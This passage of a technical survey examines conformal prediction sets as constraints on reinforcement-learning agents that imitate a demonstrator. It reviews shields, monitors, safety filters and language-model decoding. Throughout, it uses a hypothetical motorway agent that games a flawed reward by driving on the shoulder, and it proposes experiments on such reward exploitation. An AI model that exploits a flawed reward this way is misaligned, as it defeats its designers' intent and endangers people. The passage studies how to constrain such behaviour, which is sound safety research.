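*On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth, 2023) derives a formula for the average size of a set. For a short list of actions, the formula adds up each action's chance of being included. With 99 independent calibration pairs and α = 0.1, an action is included if at most 89 of the calibration scores are lower than its own. An action that scores as more unusual than 80% of the driver's own actions is almost certain to be included. The chance is 54% for an action more unusual than 90% of them, and about 3% for one more unusual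 than 95%. The set therefore contains roughly the actions that the imitator scores as less unusual than the most unusual tenth of the driver's own.

When a demonstrator's choices vary, the sets must be large however good the imitator is. If a driver chooses among four actions with equal probability, each action adds at most 25 percentage points of coverage, so 90% coverage takes 3.6 actions on average. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) quotes a more general bound by Correia and colleagues, which relates set size to the entropy of the right answer, a measure of how unpredictable it is. This bound is looser, requiring only about 2.6 actions for this driver in the sets that contain the driver's action.

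How varied the driver seems also depends on what the imitator can observe. A driver who changes lanes whenever the car behind gets too close looks erratic to an imitator without a rear camera. Zhang and Bates (2026) measured this effect in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* by giving a classifier its input features one at a time. On a task with 26 letters and 90% coverage, the sets averaged 4.5 letters when the features arrived in random order, and 2.8 when each new feature was the one that shrank the sets most.

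They also found that a more accurate top prediction doesn't guarantee smaller sets. On artificial data with 40 classes, choosing features for accuracy made the top prediction right 76.8% of the time, with sets of 3.6 classes. Choosing them for set size gave 75.0% and 2.2 classes. Set size also depends on how well the model ranks the less likely options, so a team that selects its imitator by how often the top prediction matches the driver could easily end up with larger sets than necessary. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) reports that once accuracy has levelled off, more confident models produce larger sets with the cumulative score.

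In Zhang and Bates's tests, switching from the probability score to the cumulative score increased the average set size from 2.8 to 3.4 letters, and from 12.7 to 15.7 image categories out of 100.

A probability cutoff implies a penalty for each kind of error. Zhang and Bates prove that if the imitator's probabilities are right, and the penalty for leaving out the right action is 1/λ times the penalty for including one more action, the set with the lowest expected penalty contains every action with a probability of at least λ. A cutoff of 0.05 therefore makes one omission as bad as 20 extra actions. It also gives an extra "ease off" the same penalty as an extra "shoulder", which no designer would choose deliberately.

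### Lowering alpha

Suppose the car comes up behind a slow lorry. The reward counts distance and ignores the rule about the shoulder.

| Action | Demonstrator | Imitator | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off | 0.55 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Move left | 0.25 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Move right | 0.14 | 0.12 | 9 |
| Hold speed | 0.06 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Shoulder | 0.00 | 0.06 | 12 |
| Brake hard | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1 |

The designers calibrate the probability score at three values of α and get the cutoffs below.

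| α | Cutoff | Set size | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly admitted | Best available reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 2 | Move right, hold speed | None | 6 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 3 | Hold speed | None | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 5 | None | Shoulder | 12 |

Lowering α from 0.20 to 0.10 is a real improvement, since the agent gains a manoeuvre that the driver uses and that rightly earns more reward. Lowering it to 0.05 restores the last of the driver's options but also lets the agent use the shoulder, which accounts for the whole increase in reward. A team that tuned α by reward would see 6, 9 and 12 and choose 0.05, the worst setting.

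No value of α produces a set that includes holding speed but excludes the shoulder, because the imitator ranks the shoulder slightly higher. Only a better imitator or a different score can produce such a set.

### The ceiling on performance

An agent can beat its demonstrator by making the demonstrator's best moves every time. Suppose a journey has ten junctions, each with two lanes. The faster lane saves a minute, and the driver picks it half the time. The driver saves five minutes on an average journey and all ten minutes on one journey in 1,024. If every prediction set contains both lanes, the agent can save ten minutes on every journey.

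The agent can't make moves that the demonstrator would never make, even when they would be safe for a machine. Human drivers leave a gap of about two seconds because they need time to react. Cars that brake within a tenth of a second might safely follow more closely, so more of them would fit on the same road. If the demonstrator never follows that closely, the agent can't either, even if it predicts danger perfectly. The ceiling can also exclude good moves that the demonstrator makes only occasionally, like moving right at α = 0.20.

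Suppose that in every state the best permitted action is worth at most δ less than the best of all actions, assuming unrestricted, optimal choices afterwards. By a standard argument, the best policy within the sets then loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 10. The bound doesn't help much if leaving out a single action can cause a large loss, as when a set omits emergency braking, and the agent may then do worse than the demonstrator.

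Some evidence suggests that an agent restricted in this way can still make useful gains. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, used the records of 20,940 patients with sepsis to learn when to give each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, and in each state the agent could consider only treatments that clinicians had given at least five times. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The clinicians averaged 73.1, and the best learned policy had an estimated value of about 92.

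A gain that large is hard to believe because, ignoring the discount, it would mean that deaths fell from about 13% to 4%. Nobody tried the policy on patients, and Tang and colleagues warn that estimating a policy's value from old records is difficult. Still, the result suggests that recombining the treatments clinicians already use could improve care.

### When good actions come in two groups

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the shape of the set matters as much as its size. *ZipDrift* (Zhang, 2026) used a simulation of a small racing car to study how a controller should prepare to pass a slower car. In 53% of situations, the good settings formed two groups, one for passing on each side, separated by settings that led to a crash. A model that learned the average of the good settings crashed in 43% of such situations in the test set.

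A robot in *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) failed in the same way. It learned by ordinary imitation from 100 demonstrations of pushing a block past an obstacle, half to the left and half to the right. It averaged the two paths and pushed the block into the obstacle.

Conformal calibration can't fix an imitator that averages demonstrations of steering left and right around an obstacle. If the imitator predicts a single angle and the nonconformity score is the distance from it, the threshold has to be large enough to include both the left and right turns. The set then also contains every angle between them, and steering straight at the obstacle has the lowest score.

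The remedy is an imitator that predicts a density over all angles. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, 2026) scores each value by the total probability the model assigns to values with at least as high a density, which is a continuous version of the cumulative score. The resulting set can consist of separate pieces and leave out the gap. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) compared single intervals with sets in separate pieces, using artificial data with two peaks four units apart and a coverage target of 80%. Two interval methods produced average widths of 4.82 and 4.67, while the sets in separate pieces had a total width of 2.07, so more than half of each interval covered values that rarely occurred in the data.

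Wu and colleagues point out that when a set has separate pieces, the piece for a less common behavior vanishes entirely once the density cutoff rises above that behavior's peak. A tiny change in the cutoff could therefore remove a driver's less common way around an obstacle from the set.

The gap between habits may not be empty, either. Many imitators generate actions by passing random noise through a smooth function. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a function can cover widely separated habits only by changing very steeply or by producing some "bridge" actions between them. A low enough cutoff would admit those bridge actions. The paper also reports that few states in the standard simulated robot benchmarks have several distinct habits, and that plain averaging remained competitive there. Success on those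 benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an imitator can handle two habits.

An agent can alternate between steering left and right even if the set has a perfect gap between them. If it switches ten times a second, every action is permitted, but the car drives straight into the obstacle. Building the sets over short sequences of actions, which many recent imitation-learning models already predict, would prevent most of this.

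### Empty sets and very large ones

Empty sets can come from a good imitator as well as a bad one. Wu and colleagues classified breast tumours as benign or malignant with a coverage target of 80%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 80.5% of cases with an average of 0.81 options per set, so at least 19% of the sets were empty and nearly all the others were right. The sets were empty because the model was more accurate than the target required. If a driving agent produces many empty sets, its designers should check whether α is too high before concluding that the car is in unfamiliar territory.

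Very large sets need a rule too, because an agent with five of six actions available is close to unconstrained. The simplest response is to hand control to a person. If that is impractical, the designers can cap the size at four by giving an infinite nonconformity score to every action the imitator ranks fifth or lower. They have to do this before calibration, so that the threshold for the remaining actions makes up for the lost coverage. If the demonstrator takes the excluded actions too often for the threshold to compensate, it becomes infinite, which means the cap and α are incompatible.

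### Sets for people to choose from

Most of the evidence on useful set sizes comes from systems that narrow the options for a person. Straitouri and colleagues had each participant play ten games of fighting a wildfire in a forest, shown as a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire could then spread from the others.

An AI agent rated every burning tile, and the system rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The player could choose any tile rated within ε of the best one. With ε near 0 the player had to follow the AI, and with ε = 1 every burning tile was available. Across many values of ε, with 400 games at each, players did best with ε around 0.1.

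Their algorithm for finding a good ε divides the range in half and tries the midpoint of each half in several games. It then drops any interval that does clearly worse than the best, halves the rest, and repeats the test with more games. This works because the average result changes smoothly with ε, which the team ensured by adding a small random boost to the ratings of all tiles except the top one. The same trick might help with permitted sets, where a tiny change in the threshold can suddenly admit the shoulder permanently. With a random boost, the shoulder would be admitted only occasionally at first.

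In medicine, the sets are meant to give the clinician several treatments to choose from. Tang and colleagues' 2020 system listed treatments with expected results nearly as good as the best, so that a clinician could weigh side effects or the patient's wishes. When they allowed a 5% loss, half of the states had more than one treatment. Healthier patients had longer lists, probably because the choice mattered less for them. For some patients, the highest doses counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment, perhaps because these patients were so ill that neither made much difference to survival. A clinician would still have strong reasons to prefer one.

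*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to treatment choice. Records don't show which treatment would have been best for a patient, so the method estimates it, calibrates on the estimates, and replaces some of them with random treatments to make the sets more cautious. In a simulation with four treatments, the sets held about 1.5 treatments when the underlying estimates were good and 3.5 when they were poor. In both cases, the sets contained a best treatment at least 97% of the time.

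They also applied the method to 18,538 fertility treatment cycles with six possible hormone doses. As they reduced the randomness, the high doses fell out of the sets and the middle ones stayed. A doctor could then pick the lowest dose in the set to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries, a risk the system's objective did not include.

### When the chooser maximises reward

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues argue that a set has a value only once someone specifies who will choose from it. They evaluate sets for a chooser who picks at random and for one who picks as clinicians did in the past. Tang and colleagues instead assume the worst choice in the set. These assumptions give very different values for the sets in the slow lorry example. Suppose the reward is right about every action except using the shoulder, whose true value to the designers is −50.

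| α | Random choice | Demonstrator's habits | Agent that maximises the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 9 |
| 0.05 | −5.2 | 5.3 | −50 |

A chooser with the demonstrator's habits loses nothing when the set grows from three actions to five, because it ignores the shoulder. The agent makes the best use of the two smaller sets but the worst use of the largest. So evidence that people choose well from large sets doesn't carry over to an optimising agent, for which the worst-case value is the safer measure.

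Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues treat an empty set as full deferral and let the clinician choose from every treatment. This convention would be harmful for an agent because it would remove the constraint exactly when no action is plausible under the imitator.

Separating the job of listing actions from the job of choosing one also helps a hard-set agent. In the wildfire game, a machine drew up the list and a person chose from it, and the pair did better than either alone, presumably because they made different mistakes. A hard-set agent reverses the roles, with a model that imitates people drawing up the list and the reward determining the choice. The agent takes a bad action only if the imitator scores it as plausible and the reward ranks it first, so the constraint still helps when both are imperfect. But a longer list creates more chances for both to be wrong about the same action.

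Zhang's racing experiments show this effect. The system generated candidate settings for the controller and used the one rated best by a learned critic, a model that predicts how well each setting will perform. Crashes occurred in 8.7% of episodes with one candidate and in fewer than 1% with eight. With many more candidates, the results got worse again because the system increasingly picked settings that the critic had overrated.

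## Experiments in reinforcement learning and robotics

Several teams have combined conformal prediction with reinforcement learning or robot control, but their prediction sets rarely contain a demonstrator's actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) uses sets of positions where a vehicle might be, and *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang et al., 2025) uses sets of answers to a question. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros et al., 2026) and *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) calibrate the errors of a model that predicts how a machine will move. Upadhyay calibrates errors in value estimates, and Kim and colleagues calibrate predictions of failure.

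The difference matters because an extra position, like an extra diagnosis in the X-ray experiment, can only make the agent more cautious, while an extra permitted action can do harm.

| Work | What the set or threshold covers | What it blocks | Guarantee | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarbro and colleagues | Possible positions | Actions unsafe in any of them | Covers the true position, on average | Fewer failures, more dead ends |
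| Si and colleagues | Answers | Steps the policy finds improbable | Covers the right answer if any sequence of steps finds it | Cheapest method to reach 90% coverage |
| Ma and colleagues | Errors in predicted motion | Nothing during use | Lower bound on the chance of a safe run | Longer certificates than five rivals |
| Upadhyay | Errors in value estimates | Nothing | None for each state | 85.2 against 81.6 |
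| Zhou and colleagues | Errors in predicted motion | Accelerations that leave too small a gap | One step, on average, under further conditions | 94.3% safe runs against 74.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Predicted risk in runs that spilled | Pours above the threshold | Limits the share of spills let through | 14% let through, target 12% |

### A shield built from possible positions

A shield removes dangerous actions before the agent chooses. Scarbro and colleagues built one for a plane that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. In their simulator, a small wheeled robot stood in for the plane. The vehicle has 15 possible states, one for each combination of five distances from the centreline and three headings, and it can go straight, left or right.

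1. For every state and action, compute the risk, which is the lowest probability of failure within five steps that the vehicle could achieve after taking that action. Failure means leaving the taxiway or turning too far.
2. Permit an action in a state if its risk is at most λ.
3. In use, apply conformal prediction to the vision network's output for each camera image. The result is a set of states that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α.
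4. Permit only the actions that step 2 allows in every state in the set.

If the prediction set contains positions at both the far left and the far right of the taxiway, the only safe action may be turning right from the first and turning left from the second. No action is then safe for every position in the set, so the vehicle is stuck. Earlier shields avoided this by always allowing the least dangerous action, even when all of them were dangerous.

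The team collected 5,500 images and used 15% of them for calibration. They tested coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5% against a baseline shield that uses only the network's top prediction. At 95% coverage, the vehicle completed more runs than it did with the baseline. At the higher levels, it failed less often but got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

A model checker calculated these probabilities from a table of how often the network produced each set in each state. The calculation draws a new set at every step, so it leaves out errors that persist, such as several seconds of wrong predictions caused by a shadow in the camera image.

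Scarbro and colleagues aim to guarantee that a permitted action has a risk of at most λ with probability at least 1 − α, but they leave the proof to future work. This is because they calibrated on images from random positions, while a shielded vehicle visits a different mix of positions, which the network may be worse at recognising. The same problem applies to permitted sets.

Even with a proof, the guarantee would be optimistic, because the risk in step 1 assumes that after this action the vehicle will have its exact position and always take the safest action. At the next step, the real vehicle still has to estimate its position from the same camera, and its policy may choose a higher-reward action over the safest one.

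They prove that a vehicle that always knows its position and never gets stuck has a probability of failure over m steps of at most 1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is 96%, which is a weak guarantee. Keeping the bound below 5% for the same number of steps would require a λ of about 0.0017.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), two members of the team, later pointed out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that a change of policy can break the exchangeability that conformal shields need. They instead estimated how often the network gives each output in each state, with a confidence interval for every rate. These rates don't depend on where the vehicle goes. The new shield improved safety in four simulated tasks, although the version with the full guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

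Designers could treat a demonstrator's actions the same way, because a driver's habits in a given state don't depend on the agent's route either. But they would need a short list of states with enough recordings of each.

### A policy trained to meet a coverage target

Si and colleagues combined a small language model with GPT-4o to answer questions cheaply. In each round, the small model reasons and answers, then GPT-4o judges the answer and offers a correction. The policy is a third, much smaller network that can accept the small model's answer, accept GPT-4o's answer, or start another round, for at most four rounds.

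Their method, Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), turns this policy into a set of actions with a cutoff κ:

C(o) = {a : π(a | o) ≥ κ}

Here, o is what the policy observes and π(a | o) is the probability it gives to action a. The system then carries out every action in the set. If the set contains both "accept the small model's answer" and "start another round", the system keeps the answer and continues. It can therefore return up to eight answers. A question counts as covered if any returned answer is right, or if no sequence of actions would have found the right answer.

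Training repeats four steps. The system runs the policy on some questions, updates its estimates of cost and coverage, changes the policy to lower the cost within a coverage constraint and a small KL limit, and adjusts κ. It bases the estimates on a stand-in policy that picks at random within the set, because searching over all possible sets would be too hard. The printed formula for κ raises the cutoff after a miss, which would make the next set smaller, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

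The coverage constraint in training is also loose, since it applies to an upper bound on coverage rather than to coverage itself. The firmer guarantee comes from freezing the policy at the end and recalibrating κ on 200 held-out questions.

The table shows results with Llama-2-7B as the small model and a 90% target. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. Costs are in US cents for the whole test set.

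| Method | HotpotQA: cost | HotpotQA: coverage | MMLU: cost | MMLU: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, one answer | 4.7 | 83% | 9.2 | 70% |
| Same policy, calibrated afterwards | 7.8 | 91% | 22.3 | 90% |
| Fixed limits on GPT-4o's uncertainty | 9.2 | 92% | 17.0 | 92% |
| CCPO | 6.6 | 90% | 7.9 | 92% |

CCPO returned slightly more than two answers per question on average. Its advantage over calibrating after training probably comes from learning with the cutoff in place. Si and colleagues observe that ordinary training produces extreme probabilities, so a small change in the cutoff changes coverage a lot. With an 80% target on HotpotQA, the advantage disappeared because nearly every method needed only one answer per question to meet the target.

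This is encouraging for step 5 of the hard-set algorithm, which also trains the agent under the constraint it will have in use. But Si and colleagues train the probabilities that define the set to reduce cost. If designers trained an imitator on reward in this way, the reward for using the shoulder could push that action's probability above the cutoff without reducing coverage. This is another reason to keep the imitator frozen.

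Running every permitted action is also impossible for a car, which can't both brake and swerve.

### Certifying a whole policy

Ma and colleagues calculate how likely an agent's policy is to stay safe, without changing the agent's actions. Their method, ReCORS, combines conformal prediction with reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach.

1. Train a policy, along with a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
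2. From a given starting state, use the model to predict each state over the next K steps.
3. Draw a region around each prediction, large enough to contain the whole real run with probability at least 1 − α. Conformal prediction sets the sizes, using 1,000 runs of the policy.
4. Certify the starting state if none of the regions touches an unsafe state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N new starting states and record the share v that pass.

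The probability of a safe run is then at least

(v − √(log(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

where δ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. The experiments use α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if all 2,000 states pass, the bound is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 83%. A team that wanted to certify 99% would need a much smaller α, and hence larger regions that touch unsafe states more often.

The theorem assumes that the regions reach their coverage from each starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. Average coverage still gives a similar bound. If a share x of starting states pass and the regions miss at most α of runs overall, then at least x − α of runs are safe, compared with x(1 − α) in the theorem. With x = 0.97 and α = 0.1, both bounds are about 87%.

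Training encourages the policy to earn reward, stay in states where the regions are small, and keep those regions away from unsafe states. The horizon starts short and lengthens during training. Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five safe reinforcement learning methods on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a car in its lane and flying a drone past obstacles.

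On the pole task, ReCORS's certificate remained useful for at least 50 steps, while no other method's was useful beyond 20 steps, or one second. In the drone tasks, two other methods had long certificates, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place. On a simulated running robot, two methods earned more reward than ReCORS but had weaker certificates.

ReCORS handles the agent's effect on the world well because the calibration runs come from the policy under test. But it depends on a written list of unsafe states, which may have the same gaps as the reward. In the lane task, the list would rule out the shoulder because it includes any position more than 0.7 metres from the centre.

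### UNIQ and the conformal scale factor

Upadhyay's UNIQ uses conformal prediction to adjust how cautiously an offline agent values each state. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never estimates the value of an action missing from the recorded data. IQL places a state's value between the average and the best of its recorded actions, and a parameter τ sets how close that value is to the best. IQL uses the same τ for every state, while UNIQ sets τ separately for each one.

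UNIQ trains several value networks and measures how much they disagree about a state's value. On a held-out fifth of the record, it also measures the error between each state's estimated value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It sets the threshold q at the 90% conformal quantile of these errors. If the networks disagree by more than q, UNIQ moves τ towards 0.5. Otherwise, it moves τ towards 0.90 or 0.95.

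On nine simulated walking, running and hopping tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three training runs, compared with a published average of 81.6 for IQL. UNIQ scored higher than IQL on every task, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. Two methods that require more computation, ReBRAC and EDAC, averaged 89.7 and 92.9.

Conformal prediction guarantees that a new transition's error will fall below q at least 90% of the time. UNIQ compares q with the networks' disagreement rather than their error, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Upadhyay accordingly describes q as a scale factor for each task and says it gives no guarantee for individual states. The median error might also work as the scale factor.

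The ablations don't show that calibration helps, either. Upadhyay reports that removing calibration lowered the score on one hopping task from 59.3 to 16.1, but the uncalibrated run also had a larger penalty for disagreement. With that same penalty, the calibrated version scored 13.7, slightly worse than the uncalibrated run.

Across four tasks, the full method averaged 59.4. A version with a single value network averaged 59.1, even though it had no disagreement between networks to measure and so used the same τ in every state. These are single runs, so differences of a few points mean little. UNIQ may well improve on IQL, but the 85.2 result isn't evidence that conformal prediction caused the improvement.

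### A filter for cruise control

The experiment closest to the motorway agent uses a filter for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Zhou and colleagues took already-trained policies, most of them from offline reinforcement learning, and tested them on heavier cars, steeper roads and weaker engines.

Their filter predicts the next state for each possible acceleration, using up to eight models of the car. It permits an acceleration only if every active model predicts a gap that exceeds the required gap by at least a calibrated margin. The required gap is 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. The filter then applies the permitted acceleration closest to the one the policy chose. If none is permitted, the car brakes as hard as its limits allow.

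The margin started as the conformal threshold from 500 recorded transitions at α = 0.1, and the filter enlarged it when recent errors were larger. Over 2,400 simulated runs, the car kept the required gap for the whole run in 94.3% of cases, compared with 74.4% for a filter that used one model and no conformal margin. There were no collisions with any method.

Most of that difference doesn't come from calibration. In a controlled comparison, adding a fixed conformal margin raised the share of safe runs from 83.0% to 87.6%. The best filter reached 99.0% without a conformal margin, using all eight models and a hand-set limit on how quickly the gap could shrink. In a smaller test, a fixed margin the team had chosen on development data kept 162 of 180 runs safe, against 158 for the adaptive version. That difference is well within chance, but it gives no reason to prefer the adaptive margin.

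*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) applies a similar margin while a robot is still learning how its body moves. This is harder because the model errors change as the robot learns.

### Monitors with a fallback, and KnowNo

Other systems let the agent act freely until a warning score passes a conformal threshold, then switch to a fallback. Kim and colleagues, whose robot arm also lifted the pan of wax, had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A learned model predicted the probability that the next movements would spill rice. If the probability was too high, the robot switched to a fallback movement.

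They calibrated the threshold on 50 runs that had ended in a spill, aiming to let through at most about 12% of spills. The robot had to stop whenever the predicted risk reached 2% if it had only a camera, or 24% if it also had a touch sensor.

| Sensors | Full bottle: pours let through | Empty bottle: pours let through |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both versions were close to the target, at seven spills in 50 runs. The better sensor let the robot take more harmless actions, since the camera alone could hardly tell a full bottle from an empty one, but it didn't make the robot safer. This is good evidence that calibration can hold an error rate steady even with a poor model, but that the robot then takes fewer harmless actions.

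*Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a monitor that warns of a failure a chosen time in advance. The paper proves that, for any trained policy, the rate of failures without such a warning stays below a chosen limit if the episodes are exchangeable. In simulations that included a walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles, this rate rose fairly gently when the episodes were not exchangeable.

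Like the warning system that Feldman and colleagues built from flagged flights, both monitors need examples of the failures they are meant to catch.

In KnowNo, the 2023 household robot planner, an extra option in the prediction set does little harm because a person makes the final choice. If that person chooses correctly, the robot takes a wrong step only when the right one is missing from the set, so the coverage guarantee also limits the rate of wrong steps. This limit does not hold for an agent that maximises a flawed reward, because the agent may choose a wrong action even when the set contains the right one.

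### What carries over to a demonstrator's actions

These experiments show that calibration tends to reach its target when the calibration cases are whole runs of the final system. CCPO came within about two percentage points of its 90% target on its test questions, and the rice monitor came within two points of its 12% target.

This is hard to do with permitted sets, because a robot's own runs show whether rice spilled or where the robot ended up, but not what the demonstrator would have done in the same states.

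The experiments also provide little evidence about flawed rewards. In each one, the designers had already defined what counts as unsafe or correct, and used that definition to build or calibrate the constraint. A filter that keeps a car three metres from the next one is useful, but it would not have stopped the motorway agent from using the shoulder.

Tests that isolated the effect of calibration found a modest gain or none. The gain was about five points in cruise control, where a hand-tuned method did better, and roughly zero for UNIQ. CCPO provides the strongest evidence for building the conformal set into training, but the methods it was compared with also had conformal guarantees.

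### The missing experiment

A direct test of conformal action constraints would train the agent on a flawed reward and keep the true reward hidden until the end. Earlier experiments cover parts of this test. Carey tested quantilizers on misleading rewards, Cohen and colleagues tested a KL budget on a sentiment score, and Fujimoto and colleagues tested an uncalibrated mask on a correct reward. The useful next step would be to compare a hard conformal set, a KL budget and a likelihood-ratio cap on the same tasks, with the same recordings and imitator.

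The first experiments should use a program as the demonstrator. Researchers could then look up its exact probability of taking any action in any state, and count how often the prediction sets include an action it would never take. With a human demonstrator, they could only estimate this.

The tasks should contain several kinds of flaw, because the arguments for the three limits predict different winners.

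| What the flawed reward encourages | Hard set | KL budget | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action the demonstrator never takes | Blocks it if the imitator's probability is below the cutoff | Allows it until the budget runs out | Keeps it rare if the imitator does |
| Constant use of an ordinary action | No protection | Limits how often | Limits how often |
| A harmful sequence of ordinary actions | Little protection | Some, if the budget covers the whole episode | Little, if the cap applies to each step |

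Driving on the shoulder is an example of the first flaw, and always moving left is an example of the second. Trapping the ball between two bumpers in Carey's pinball game could be an example of the third, since it may take only ordinary moves.

The comparison should also include plain imitation, an agent with no constraint, and discrete BCQ with its usual threshold of 0.3. Discrete BCQ matters most because it uses the same kind of mask without calibration. If the conformal set outperforms a KL budget but not discrete BCQ, the improvement comes from masking rather than calibration.

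The two methods also have to have equal information. Conformal policy control needs labels for harm, while a hard set needs only demonstrations. In one version of the test, the researchers should supply the ratio cap with labels that omit the flaw, as forgetful designers would. In another, they should supply it with complete labels and also use those labels to calibrate a hard set on unacceptable actions.

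The researchers should test each method at a range of settings, such as α from 0.2 down to 0.01 for the hard set and budgets from 1 to 50 nats for the KL limit, and plot the true reward against the flawed reward for every setting. Comparing only one setting of each would be misleading, because any method looks safe if it barely lets the agent depart from imitation, as with the drones that stayed in place. They should also record which setting a designer would pick if they could see only the flawed reward. In the slow lorry example, that designer would choose the α that allows use of the shoulder.

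Two further variations would test the weakest assumptions:

- **Imitator quality.** Train imitators on 1%, 10% and all of the recordings, and leave most emergencies out of one version. Coverage in the demonstrator's states should stay at its target throughout, while the number of wrongly admitted actions should rise as the imitator gets worse.
- **The agent's own states.** Measure coverage separately in the demonstrator's states and in the agent's, and compare an imitator that reads the recent history with one that doesn't. This would show whether the agent can loosen its own constraint through a series of permitted steps.

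The test would take little compute. To distinguish an agent that uses the shoulder on 1% of journeys from one that uses it on 3%, the researchers would need about 770 simulated journeys for each. They would also have to train each agent perhaps 20 times, because two agents with the same constraint may find different ways to exploit the reward. One agent in 20 using the shoulder in every jam is a very different problem from all 20 using it occasionally, but an average could hide the difference, so the researchers should report the worst runs too.

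## Experiments in language model decoding

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. In the terms used so far, the state is the text up to that point, the action is the next token, the demonstrator is whoever wrote the human text, and the imitator is the pretrained model. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to choose the next token.

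Demonstrations are much easier to collect for language models than for driving, because every token of a held-out text provides a state and the demonstrator's action. But there are tens or hundreds of thousands of possible actions instead of six. Human text also includes scams and insults, so designers who want a permitted set to define acceptable behaviour have to calibrate it on text by people they trust.

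### Top-p sampling

Sampling each token from the model's full probability distribution often produces gibberish. If the implausible tokens together hold 2% of the probability at each step, a 200-token answer has a 98% chance of containing at least one of them. Always choosing the most probable token avoids this, but the text tends to be dull and repetitive.

Top-p sampling, a common method that Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose total exceeds p, and draws from that group. The cumulative score permits the same set, including the token that crosses the threshold, but in top-p sampling a designer picks p by hand instead of calibrating it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Min-p sampling keeps every token with at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability, which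 is the rule discrete BCQ applies to actions.

All three rules are guesses about which tokens a person might write. Language models give some probability to every token, including those nobody would write in that place. Suppose a model's probabilities were 95% the true human distribution and 5% an even spread over 50,000 tokens. A token nobody would write would get 0.05/50,000, or one in a million, and any token somebody might write would get more. Real models' errors are less uniform, so a cutoff can't separate the two groups so cleanly.

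### Calibrating p

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, tested whether a top-p set with p = 0.9 contains the human author's next word 90% of the time. They ran OPT, a family of language models from 2022, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and collected 245,923 predictions. The models were overconfident, so the sets contained that word less than 90% of the time. The overconfidence was worst where a model seemed most certain, and slightly worse in larger models.

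To fix this, they sorted the predictions into ten groups by entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and calibrated p separately in each group. Neighbouring tokens in a sentence aren't exchangeable, but the thresholds were similar when they used only one random token per sentence.

A model with 350 million parameters then continued 1,000 prompts, and the results were scored on MAUVE and BERTScore, which both measure how similar generated text is to human text. Calibrated sampling scored 0.933 on MAUVE and 0.840 on BERTScore, while ordinary top-p sampling with p = 0.9 scored 0.920 and 0.843. Calibration made little difference to the quality of the text. This test could not measure coverage, because there is no human next word to compare with once the model is continuing its own text.

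If a model is overconfident, p must be above 0.9 to reach 90% coverage, so calibration adds some low-probability tokens back to the set. As with discrete BCQ, calibration can loosen a hand-set mask.

### 847 tokens or four

With a large vocabulary, the cumulative score can produce enormous sets. Kotla and Kotla used Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, to predict the first token of answers to reading questions, with a coverage target of 90%.

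| Method | Coverage | Average set size | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative score | 91.2% | 847 | 612 |
| With a vocabulary mask | 90.8% | 142 | 98 |
| With temperature 0.1 | 76.4% | 3.1 | 2 |
| With both | 89.7% | 4.3 | 3 |

The mask removes 1,847 special or unprintable tokens and another 198,432 whose probability never exceeded one in 100,000 on a separate sample of 1,000 questions. The low temperature then concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. After "The capital of France is", the final set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located", all of which could begin a sensible continuation.

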